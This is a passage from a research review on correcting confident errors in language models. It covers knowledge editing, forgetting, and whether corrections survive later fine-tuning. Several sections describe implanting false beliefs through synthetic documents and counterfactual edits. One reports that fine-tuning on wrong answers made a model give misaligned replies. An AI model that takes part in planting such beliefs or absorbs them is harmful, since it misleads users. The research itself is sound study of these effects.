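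The model trained on the false law of gravity applied it when solving physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training had made the new answer dominant in one setting without removing the old one, much as people in the first hypercorrection experiment could still list their old errors minutes after learning the right answers. (A challenge doesn't alter the weights, so this is not the same as an old answer returning after further training.)

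Less plausible claims also took more training. Models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but for egregious claims the results were still improving at 40,000. For the more plausible claims, the researchers could repeat a much smaller set of documents without weakening the result, but this worked less well for egregious claims. In one case, acceptance fell from 80% to 50% when they replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones and kept the total amount of training the same.

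Slocum and colleagues could partly predict which claims would succeed from the probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions that also offered the true one. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in most of their tests, and was a better predictor than the model's own ratings of how plausible each claim was.

We can't tell from this finding whether the old answer or the new one matters more. The researchers normalised the probabilities across the two options, so a false option at .01 implies a true one at .99. As a result, a firmly held old answer and an implausible new one give the same score. To separate the two, the researchers would need each answer's probability among all possible answers, as in the comparison where the right answer starts at .01 and the wrong one at either .95 or .20.

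The egregious claims also conflict with more related knowledge than the others do. Someone who accepts a false report about a golfer has little else to revise, but an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with planetary orbits, tides and much of physics. These conflicts might lead a model to abandon the claim when challenged, even if it had been no more confident in the original statement than in many facts that researchers have easily overwritten.

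In a follow-up that gives another reason for caution, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false claims, placing the relevant claim before each document. They wanted a single model that would act on any new claim given to it in the same form. After training on 10,000 claims, the model did so 86% of the time on simple questions about claims it had not trained on, compared with 9% for the original model.

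When a user pushed back, the model again had trouble maintaining egregious claims, but it also had trouble maintaining claims about events after its training data ended, for which it had no old answer to return to. In other tests, Sutradhar and Roger found that it tended to attribute claims about these later events to the prompt instead of treating them as its own knowledge. A model that abandons a new answer under pressure is therefore not necessarily returning to a firmly held old one.

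### Counterfactual edits as a guide to corrections

Most of these editing experiments replaced true answers with false ones, so a model may resist an edit because the original fact is consistent with much else it has learned. People in Metcalfe and Eich's experiments showed no reliable hypercorrection when true answers were replaced with false ones. If models behave similarly, true answers held with confidence could be hard to overwrite even though confident errors are easy to correct.

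Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, separated the two situations. They had edited models write short articles about the subject of each edit and about something closely related to it. If an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower and about the Champ de Mars, the park where it stands. A program the researchers had trained to imitate survey ratings then scored the articles from 1 to 7. Edit consistency measured how well the articles fitted the new fact, and factual consistency measured how well they preserved other facts.

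The researchers sorted the edits by what the model had known beforehand. Correcting a wrong fact generally scored higher on edit consistency than adding a fact where the model had none, while replacing a true fact with a false one scored slightly lower. The human results would suggest this pattern.

The pattern reversed for factual consistency, with corrections mostly doing worse than additions and counterfactual edits doing better. Rosati and colleagues suggest that when a fact is new to a model, the model may also lack related facts it needs for the article. This could explain why counterfactual edits did better, but not why corrections did worse.

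The differences were small, and the researchers did not measure how confident the models had been in their errors. The advantage of corrections over additions is more like Butterfield and Metcalfe's finding that people learned more answers to questions they had got wrong than to questions they had left blank. In both cases, having any answer may be a sign of knowing something about the subject.

Rosati and colleagues also found that many counterfactual edits do not replace a fact the model knew. In their sample of 100 edits from CounterFact, only 8% replaced a fact that GPT-J knew, and only 18% replaced one that a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot knew. Ge and colleagues found no link between the old answer's probability and the success of an edit, but they used the same collection and one of the same models. If GPT-J rarely knew the old answer, Ge and colleagues may have had few firmly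 held answers to study.

Short tests can also miss an old answer that remains after an edit. One edited model wrote that Nintendo had created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple had. A test that checked only the first few words would have counted the edit as a success. Across the study, short tests of whether an edit had worked correlated only weakly with ratings of the articles (.10 to .17 for edit consistency).

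*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection, that the usual datasets do not establish whether a model was wrong before the edit. It introduces HalluEditBench, which tests editing methods on errors that models actually make. An experimenter could use such a benchmark to check whether editing methods correct confident errors more often than unsure ones, by also recording the model's probability for each wrong answer and for the right one.

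## What overwriting a firm answer does to other knowledge

Training can correct a model's answer to one question but make its answers to others worse, because different answers can depend on the same weights. For example, the weights that make a model likely to answer "distance from the Sun" when asked what causes the seasons may also help it explain correctly why Mercury is hotter than Mars. Training it to answer "the tilt of the Earth's axis" could weaken both answers.

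In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) updated models from two older families, BART and T5, to correct errors the models had made. The updated models then failed on examples they had learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Jin and Ren reduced it by predicting which examples a model would forget and adding those back into the training.

If correcting confident errors damages a model's other knowledge more than correcting unsure ones, a developer who fixes them might make other answers worse. Most of the evidence about this damage comes from experiments that replaced true answers with false ones, or that trained on text to which the model assigned low probability for other reasons.

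### New facts and contradictory ones

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared teaching a model new facts with training it to contradict facts it had already learned. They used three older models (GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J) and one-sentence facts from CounterFact, such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French". They first trained a model on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new ones. In the contradiction experiments, they then trained it on statements that contradicted facts from the group of 1,000. After the first stage, they kept track of the original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradicting statements.

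After full fine-tuning on the new facts, GPT-2 Small still got about 93% of the tracked facts right. Training on contradictory facts lowered this share far more. Each cell below gives the share of tracked facts the model still got right, followed by the share of contradictory facts it learned.

| What changed the weights | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
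| Full fine-tuning | 11%, 100% | 24%, 100% | 18%, 99% |
| Fine-tuning the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new statements | 60%, 99% | 54%, 97% | 20%, 100% |
| Fine-tuning 8,000 little-used neurons | 91%, 2% | 43%, 6% | 22%, 28% |
| ROME | 89%, 24% | 43%, 30% | 15%, 16% |
| MEMIT | 96%, 0% | 98%, 0% | 61%, 20% |

Clemente and colleagues summarise this as a fall below 60% after as few as 10 to 100 contradictions. Full fine-tuning did much worse, and the model learned very little under the methods that preserved the most other knowledge.

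Full fine-tuning also needed twice as many epochs (passes through the data) to learn contradictory facts as to learn new ones. This fits the earlier calculation, since a contradictory answer has to become more probable than the model's existing one. The extra training may have caused some of the damage, but probably not all of it, because when the researchers used LoRA with the same settings for both kinds of fact, the models learned fewer of the contradictions and still lost much of their existing knowledge.

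The results for the smallest sets are hard to interpret. Under full fine-tuning, ten contradictions did more harm than 1,000, so the damage doesn't simply grow with the number of facts overwritten. Repeated training on ten sentences might be harmful whatever their content. The researchers used sets of 10 and 100 only for contradictions, so we can't compare ten contradictions with ten new facts. The contradictions also came in the third round of training and the new facts in the second, so the model had more opportunity to forget the tracked facts in the contradiction runs.

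The models are also small by current standards, and the contradictions were counterfactual edits, not corrections. The models had learned the original facts earlier in the same experiment, and might have stored them differently from facts seen throughout pretraining. But this ensured that the models had an answer to overwrite, unlike in most of the CounterFact edits that Rosati and colleagues checked. Clemente and colleagues classified each fact only as contradictory or not, so their results don't show whether damage increases with confidence in the old answer.

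Training on new facts may do more harm than one would expect from the 93% figure. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that models forget facts they had learned well when fine-tuning includes facts that are new to them. This matters for unsure errors because correcting one often means training the model on a new fact.

A developer could at least find the contradictions before training. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to sort statements as familiar, new or contradictory, and reached 98% accuracy using only a pretrained model's output probabilities. But a correction to a confident error contradicts what the model has learned, just as a falsehood does, so such a classifier would probably flag both.

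### Confident conflicts

Diao and colleagues examined individual tokens to find the source of forgetting. They define a confident conflict as a token in the training text to which the model assigns low probability while its distribution has low entropy. In their example, a model predicts "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron".

In a pilot experiment, they ignored the loss on tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both entropy and target probability. This nearly eliminated the decline on general tests. They then developed entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which keeps these tokens but gives them less weight:

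loss = −(sum over tokens of H × log p).

Here p is the probability of the target token, and H is the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens, divided by log 20 so that it lies between 0 and 1. When the model's prediction is confident, H is close to 0 and the target token has little effect on training. As the prediction becomes less certain, H rises and training on that token gets closer to normal.

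They tested the method by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 19,000 maths solutions.

| Model | Maths average | General average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4 | 76.5 |
| Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning | 69.3 | 80.1 |

The new method improved maths scores almost as much as ordinary fine-tuning and avoided most of the decline elsewhere. However, the general average combines only three tests, and most of the decline came from one, which tests whether a model can work out what Chinese pronouns refer to. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that score from 85.2 to 74.5 and the other two by 1.5 points or less. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pronoun score rose and the score on MMLU's exam questions fell instead. The new method also reduced the average decline in that model, in a model from another family, and after training on medical questions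 or software tool use.

These conflicts could be differences in wording rather than factual errors, because a larger model had written the maths solutions and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. The common conflict tokens included many names, such as "Jayden", along with rare terms and noise. But some confident tokens were useful for learning. When the researchers discarded the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the maths average fell to 65.6, lower than before training.

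The method makes confident errors harder to correct. If a model gives "distance from the Sun" nearly all the probability, the right answer is a confident conflict and gets very little weight. The two-answer calculation from earlier shows how large the effect could be. The table gives the time until the right answer leads, in the same units of training as before, treating H as a multiplier on the gradient.

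| Starting probability of the wrong answer | Starting weight | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | .22 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| .95 | .07 | 1.95 | 13 |
| .9999 | .0003 | 5.1 | about 1,650 |

The method slows every correction, but it slows corrections of the most confident errors so much that the last error would in practice never change. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts and can protect a model's confident errors.

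Other weighting rules could have the same drawback. *InfoSFT* (2026) gives the most weight to tokens in which the model has middling confidence, so it would presumably also give little weight to a right answer that starts out very improbable. These rules also don't protect other knowledge directly. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) points out that masking conflicts and weighting by entropy limit how far a model moves on the training inputs, but don't constrain its behaviour on other prompts.

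It is also unclear whether the conflict itself causes forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) notes that forgetting increases with how far an update moves the model. Overwriting a firm answer usually moves the model further than strengthening a likely one, so correcting confident errors should cause more forgetting whether the cause is the conflict or the size of the update. An experimenter could separate the two by correcting confident and unsure errors with updates of equal size and comparing what the model forgets.

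### New answers that spread

A model can also start giving a new answer to questions where it doesn't belong. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, less probable words spread further in this way. They measured the spread by dividing a word's probability after training by its probability before, averaged over other prompts on the same theme. For the text about joy and vermilion, one prompt was a sentence about the colour of sand.

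The relationship still held when the researchers compared the same word in more and less surprising contexts, using the 110 texts that shared each keyword. This comparison matters because, with a ratio like this, even a small increase can look large if the word is rare.

They also tested whether the keyword's low probability was a cause of the spread. They had the 48 texts that produced the most spread rewritten with intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising. This reduced the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and PaLM 2 still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, the rewriting worked better than simple rewording or adding the text's logical consequences, which suggests that extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

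The effect appeared after a model had seen a text only three times, with twenty batches of training between showings. The spread was much weaker on other themes, so a colour rarely turned up in answers about countries. Low probability was also a much weaker predictor of spread when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training on it. Correcting a model in conversation may therefore carry less of this risk than fine-tuning.

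The researchers found a second remedy by accident. When they discarded the largest 8% of the changes to the weights, the spread in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96%. The model retained the text and was no worse at predicting passages from Wikipedia. No one has yet explained why the largest changes matter so much for spread and so little for memory.

Correcting a confident error may be more likely to change a model's answers to other questions, because a model that is almost certain of a wrong answer gives the right one little probability. For example, after learning that the capital of Australia is Canberra and not Sydney, a model might also name Canberra as the country's largest city. But correcting an error the model is unsure about can carry the same risk, since the right answer can start out just as improbable.

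### When the new answer is false

Some of the damage in these experiments may occur because the new answers are false, in which case true corrections would do less harm. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making models forget what they know about 200 public figures. Some methods train a model to refuse questions about the person, and others train it on invented facts.

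Before training, Llama-3-8B answered 92% of questions about other subjects correctly. This fell to 74% after refusal training and to 53% after ordinary fine-tuning on invented facts. Fine-tuning on invented facts also removed less of the targeted knowledge. For every ten points of accuracy the model lost on the targets, it lost 4.4 points on other subjects with refusal training and 13 with fine-tuning on invented facts.

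The invented passages often contradicted one another. For example, one passage might give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another might give it as Tokyo. Ye and colleagues found that nearly half the pairs of invented passages pushed the weights in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages.

True corrections don't contradict one another, so they should avoid this problem, but avoiding it may do little to protect other knowledge. When the researchers made the invented passages consistent, the conflicts almost disappeared and the model forgot more about the targets, but its accuracy on other subjects stayed at about 57%. The true passages also differed from corrections because they described people the model already knew well.

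False training data can affect behaviour as well as knowledge. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to harmless questions, then asked it unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful tendencies. Such tendencies appeared in 4% of its replies after training on slightly wrong maths answers, and in more than 60% after training on the most wrong answers.

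In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on false versions of 12 news events, one at a time. They used a probe on the model's internal activity to estimate how strongly it still represented the true version. The more strongly it did, the more misaligned replies it gave (a correlation of .96 on one set of questions, with one event as an exception). The researchers also produced training data that described a coherent world in which the false version was true. Training on this data led to fewer misaligned replies for 11 of the 12 events, and the model usually ended up representing the false version as true.

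Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model cannot distinguish a true update that contradicts its knowledge from a false one. If so, correcting a confident error could have effects similar to those of training on a falsehood, especially if the training changes the model's answers but not its internal representations. The researchers did not test this. Their true examples matched the model's existing knowledge and caused no increase in misalignment. A true correction might also be easier to absorb than a falsehood.

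### Harm that ordinary tests miss

Checking that a correction worked and that other answers stayed the same may not be enough. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and then tested it on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which it had answered correctly and confidently before the edits. Each test question came with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, reported a genuine change, made a false claim, or made a false claim with a show of authority.

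Anand scored each decision by comparing the log-probabilities of the remembered answer and the alternative. A model that judges evidence well should strongly favour the passage in some cases and its own answer in others, so its scores should be widely spread. After a cautious form of LoRA training, the spread on false claims fell by 36%, although the model's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%. Random changes of the same size to the same layers reduced the spread by only 2%. The edited model's confidence also became a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Among the quarter of decisions it was most confident in, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

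The LoRA model was more damaged than its unchanged MMLU score suggests. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.8 to 29.0. Random changes that raised perplexity to 26.0 increased the main measure of error in judging evidence by .088, compared with .107 for LoRA, so general damage could explain much of the LoRA result. The MEMIT result is more convincing because error rose by .102 while perplexity rose only to 11.5 and MMLU fell only to 60.5%.

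The harm also appeared when the model had to answer from retrieved documents. For each question, Anand supplied a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after LoRA training and to 45.4% after MEMIT. The test was deliberately harsh, since real searches don't always return conflicting documents. None of the control conditions taught the model 1,000 new facts, so the harm may come from making many edits rather than specifically from overwriting old answers.

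Standard editing tests can miss severe damage. With published settings, three of the five combinations of model and editing method that Anand tried left the model guessing at random on MMLU after 1,000 edits. The tests of whether the edits had worked still showed 100% success, and the usual checks on related facts looked normal.

### Whether the other knowledge is gone

A model that stops giving a right answer may still have the knowledge behind it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model recalled 87% of a set of old facts before it was fine-tuned on new ones, and 72% once it had learned 66% of the new ones. Removing a single dominant direction from the trained model raised its recall of the old facts to 79% at the same accuracy on the new ones, while removing a random direction made no difference. Some of the old facts must therefore have survived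 in the weights even though the model had stopped giving them.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* also interprets forgetting as lost access, but describes its evidence as indirect. If a model can retain right answers that it can no longer access, it may also retain the wrong answers that a correction replaces. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that mixing pretraining data into later training greatly reduces forgetting, but some remains because a model's capacity is limited.

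## Whether corrections survive later training

Developers often train a model further after correcting it, perhaps to teach it a new task or a company's writing style. That training can change the weights the corrections depend on. The closest equivalent of the one-week delay in human experiments is therefore to correct a model, fine-tune it on something unrelated and ask the same questions again. For each error the correction fixed, the experimenter records whether the right answer remains, the original error returns or a different error appears.

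Later training can interfere with corrections in a model, much as later learning interferes with older memories in people. But people also find memories harder to retrieve when they don't use them, whereas a model's weights stay the same unless it is trained further. For a model, the delay after a correction is therefore measured by the amount of training, and its effect depends on what that training contains.

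Researchers have mostly run this test on counterfactual edits, which usually replace a true answer with a false one. In those cases, the return of the old answer would be welcome, but after a real correction it would reintroduce an error.

### How many edits survive

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, replaced 50 facts from CounterFact in each of two models and left another 100 unchanged for comparison. Before editing, the model's top answer for every fact in both groups was correct and led the runner-up by at least .1 in probability. They continued each edit until the new answer was firmly in place. They then fine-tuned the models on other material, after removing any text that shared key words with the facts. The table shows what Llama 3 8B retained after training on general questions and answers.

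| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Untouched facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN (a second network computes the change) | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Even MALMEN's edits lost more during the later training than the untouched facts did, although the two look equally durable. The edited facts started the later training at 100%. Editing had already reduced the untouched facts from 100% to about 80%, and the later training hardly affected them.

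After fine-tuning on ordinary web text, GPT-2 XL retained more of its unedited facts than of the answers ROME had installed, even though it was more confident in the installed answers right after the edit. The installed answers began with an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the unedited facts. Wen and Zhang suggest that this is because pretraining presents a fact in many wordings and spreads it over many layers, whereas an edit relies on one wording and a few layers.

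In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. The next table shows how often edits worked before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning questions. The researchers made 1,000 edits at a time from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's most probable answer. AlphaEdit is an editing method designed to leave the model's existing knowledge unchanged.

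| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

How well edits survive later training varies with the model and the training data. Full fine-tuning left nearly all of GPT-J's edits working but removed most of Llama 2's. When GPT-J was given 100 MEMIT edits and then trained with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, edit success was 89.9% after training on commonsense questions and 75.6% after training on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

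These are net figures, and some edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning. One edit was supposed to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "United States", and answered "English" only after the unrelated training. Cheng and colleagues also counted lost edits one by one, but some of those counts are hard to reconcile with the success rates, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single number. With 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, for example, success fell from 90% to 24% after DoRA training, yet the reported share of lost edits is zero.

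The two studies had conflicting results on whether limiting fine-tuning to other layers protects an edit. Wen and Zhang found that GPT-2 XL kept its edits as well as it kept its other facts when they fine-tuned only layers far from the edited layer. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers of Llama 2 removed more edits than fine-tuning all of them. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each, which disrupts knowledge that depends on several layers working together.

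When a developer corrects errors in batches, training on later batches can undo earlier corrections. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. Most conflicted with general knowledge, including one about a metal that melts when cooled. After the last fact, they tested the model on the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings, consequences and contrasts with the usual rule.

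To find out why, they taught a single fact and then ten more, and varied the two stages separately. The table gives accuracy on the first fact.

| How they taught the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Survival depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, but they found no clear effect from how they taught the first one. Repeating one sentence moves the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, so the size of the later updates may explain part of the result. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports Wen and Zhang's finding that edits trained with paraphrases survive later fine-tuning better, which conflicts with the lack of a clear effect from how the first fact was taught.

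### What replaces a lost edit

Wen and Zhang edited facts in GPT-2 XL with ROME, then tracked its answers during fine-tuning on web text. One edit, for example, changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The original answers seldom came back. When an edit was lost, the model usually gave another word of the same type, such as a different country or musical instrument.

| Stage | Most probable answers |
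|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft .26, Nokia .20 |
| After the edit | Apple .99, Nokia .004 |
| After 0.4 passes of later training | Apple .30, Intel .18 |
| After 2 passes | Intel .25, Nokia .15 |

Microsoft never returned to the top three. But it had initially led Nokia by only .06, so the example is weak evidence of what happens to an answer the model gave with high confidence.

Cheng and colleagues describe three lost edits.

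| Subject | Original answer | Edit | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| City where Laurent Cars worked | Paris | Philadelphia | London |
| Country where *Savdhaan India* originated | India | Poland | India |
| Group to which the Ramalinaceae belong | Lamiales | Lecanorales | Ramalinaceae |

They suggest that models often fall back on a more common answer with a similar meaning, as with London. The original answer returned in only one case, where the programme's title contains it. Only the last case is a true correction, since the Ramalinaceae are lichens of the order Lecanorales and the Lamiales are flowering plants. A new error, which repeats a word from the question, later replaced that correction. Three hand-picked cases can't show how common each outcome is.

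O'Neill and colleagues found that new errors often came from the later training. In 54 cases, their model failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition. Of its 327 wrong replies, 69% contained material from a fact it had learned later.

Later training can also make an old answer more probable relative to the new one without making it the model's reply. For CounterFact edits, Cheng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the original. In Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, the share of successful edits fell from 99.1% to 52.4% after LoRA training. The original answer was therefore at least as probable as the new one in almost half the cases, although a third answer may have been more probable than either. In GPT-J, the share barely changed. A retest that records only the model's reply would not detect an old answer's partial recovery.

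### Answers that remain in the weights

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that ROME and MEMIT edits don't erase the original answer, even if it seldom returns. The researchers trained masks, which set selected weights in the edited layer to zero, to make the original answers more probable than the new ones. They trained each mask on a collection of CounterFact edits and then applied it to edits of other facts. The table shows how often the original answer became more probable than the new one.

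| Model | ROME edits | MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 70% |

Without the mask, the figures were between 0% and 7%. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the layer. With the masks, the model's top answer matched its top answer before the edit in 60% to 78% of test cases, so they usually restored the original behaviour rather than just weakening the edit.

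The masks worked on facts they had not been trained on, so most of the original answers must have survived elsewhere in the model. Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to the attention layers, which pass information between words. An edit produces such a strong signal that later attention layers respond mainly to it, and the original answer has little influence. Applying the mask while making new ROME edits reduced their success rate from 98% to 38%.

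This evidence covers only two methods, both of which change one or a few layers. Ordinary corrective fine-tuning usually changes many more weights and could leave less of the old answer behind. The masks also come from a deliberate search for weights that restore old answers, which unrelated fine-tuning doesn't perform. An old answer can therefore remain in the weights and still almost never reappear, as in Wen and Zhang's experiments.

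Later changes to a model can sometimes partly restore an unrelated fact that was removed earlier. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes removing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from small models, then removing two unrelated concepts. In Qwen2-0.5B, the fact's negative log-probability rose from 0.05 to 8.91 when it was removed, then fell to 5.21 after the first unrelated removal and 4.85 after the second. The fact was still far less probable than it had been originally. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* also cites work in which knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove came back after brief training on loosely related data. Unlearning methods often suppress an answer without supplying another, whereas a correction supplies a new answer that may compete with the old one.

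Longer training might make an old answer harder to recover. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and were then fine-tuned on a version with some rules deleted. The longer the fine-tuning lasted, the more steps the networks needed to recover the deleted rules when training on the full grammar resumed. But this experiment retrained the networks directly on the old material, and it involved grammar rules rather than facts.

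Corrections can also survive in this hidden way. In the 54 cases where O'Neill and colleagues' model failed every question about a fact the researchers had taught it, a statement of the fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained from the teaching. The model could no longer use the fact, but later training had only partly undone the teaching.

Some losses partly reverse on their own. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes a model trained on the biographies of two groups of fictional people and then on new people whose details resembled only those of the second group. Recall of the first group collapsed early in the new training, partly recovered even though that group never reappeared, and then declined slowly.

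They explain this with a simplified model in which all facts share part of their internal representation. Early in the new training, every new example pushes that shared part towards the new answers, and the old facts move with it. The speed of this shift is roughly

speed = α × (average error on the new facts),

where α is the proportion of the representation that the facts share. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the model hasn't lost what distinguishes them. Once it has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift gets in the way of predicting them, and further training reverses it. Small changes to individual facts keep accumulating throughout and cause the slow decline.

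Researchers who retest a correction only once could therefore test it when it is weakest and conclude that it has been lost. Testing the same questions at several stages of the later training would show whether the correction comes back.

### Producing an answer and accepting it

The result of a retest also depends on the form of the question. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each fact. They tested generation by asking for the cure, and verification by asking whether a named substance was the cure.

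Davidson and colleagues then rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and continued training. The models began generating the new answer and practically stopped giving the old one. But when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state, and point out that the training data contained no statement that the old answer was wrong.

Accepting both answers would be a failure on a question like the cause of the seasons, though not on every question, since a disease can have two cures. After corrective fine-tuning, a model might attribute the seasons to the tilt of the Earth's axis and still agree with a user who says that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. The old error would then have a low answer probability but still have a high P(True). An experimenter who used only one of these measures could reach the wrong conclusion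 about whether the error had gone.

Davidson and colleagues also trained the models on unrelated facts after they had learned the original ones. Generation accuracy fell sharply, while verification accuracy fell more gradually and levelled off at a higher value. That value was higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the original facts. A model may therefore still recognise a correction that it no longer produces.

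Large commercial models show a similar gap, though nobody outside the companies can trace it to particular training data. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to judge scores instead, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of altered ones. Models were also asked whether a song had held a certain place in the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, in a given week. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. This difference faded as the interval approached five weeks. The result fits the idea that answers from neighbouring weeks coexist in the model, but the models could also be unsure of the exact date.

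### Whether the original confidence matters

None of these studies sorted its items by how confident the model was in the answer before it was edited or corrected, so they did not measure whether that confidence affects how well the change survives later training.

Most of the experiments also included few old answers to which the model gave a high probability. Wen and Zhang required the old answer to have a clear lead, but the answers they replaced had an average probability of only .41 in GPT-2 XL and .47 in Llama 3 8B. In Holmov and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 XL, the average was about .05. Davidson and colleagues trained an original answer into each model before replacing it, but they did not compare stronger and weaker original answers.

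Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi came closest to testing whether corrections survive later training, but they tracked answers the model already had right, not corrected errors. Their model knew 43 codes from a catalogue of gene functions before they fine-tuned it on codes from the same catalogue, and it got 24 of the 43 wrong at some point during that training. Including a code in the training cut its rate of loss by about 90%. Latent knowledge, measured by sampling before training, did not predict which codes the model would lose, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been anything from an 84% cut in the rate of loss to more than a fourfold increase. Nearly all the codes probably counted as latent knowledge anyway, because an answer that greedy decoding produces will usually turn up at least once in 50 samples.

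Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, use a method that could help test whether corrections survive later training. In one version of their experiment, they taught models 320 associations between invented entities and four labels, then trained the models on 128 new associations. Every ten steps, they measured the margin, which is the right answer's lead over its strongest rival, for 64 of the original associations. They counted an association as forgotten when its margin fell below zero. An experimenter could use corrected errors as the first set and record whether the wrong answer that overtakes the right one is the original error.

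The starting margin alone would not be enough to predict which corrections survive. Su and Zhang could predict almost perfectly how small weight changes would affect each margin, with correlations of .974 to .998, but their predictions of forgetting failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any they had checked. For some facts, they did find an upper limit on the risk of forgetting that held in all 112 conditions. This limit applies only if a fact's sensitivity to training changes by less than the fact's distance from being forgotten, with both expressed on the scale of the margin.

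The evidence supports two different predictions about corrected errors. One is that confident errors will return more often, as they did after a week in Butler, Fazio and Marsh's experiment. One reason to expect this in language models is that the same amount of training leaves the right answer with a smaller margin over an error that started out stronger. In the two-answer calculation, the right answer's margin after three units of training was roughly 0.8 over the confident error and 1.6 over the unsure one. If later training reduced both margins by 1, only the confident error would return.

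That reason no longer applies if the developer trains every correction to the same margin. Wen and Zhang did approximately this by continuing each edit until its loss fell below a threshold. Confident errors could still return more often after such training, but only if more of the old answer remained elsewhere in the weights.

The other prediction is that lost corrections will drift towards common answers or material from the later training, whatever the model's original confidence. The related words in Wen and Zhang's study and the intruding facts in O'Neill and colleagues' both support this prediction. The original answers in Wen and Zhang's study seldom came back, even though they were true and so agreed with much else the models had learned. False answers might return even less often. But a popular misconception can also have plenty of support in the pretraining text, and the models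 had too little confidence in most of the answers in these studies for those answers to represent such a misconception.

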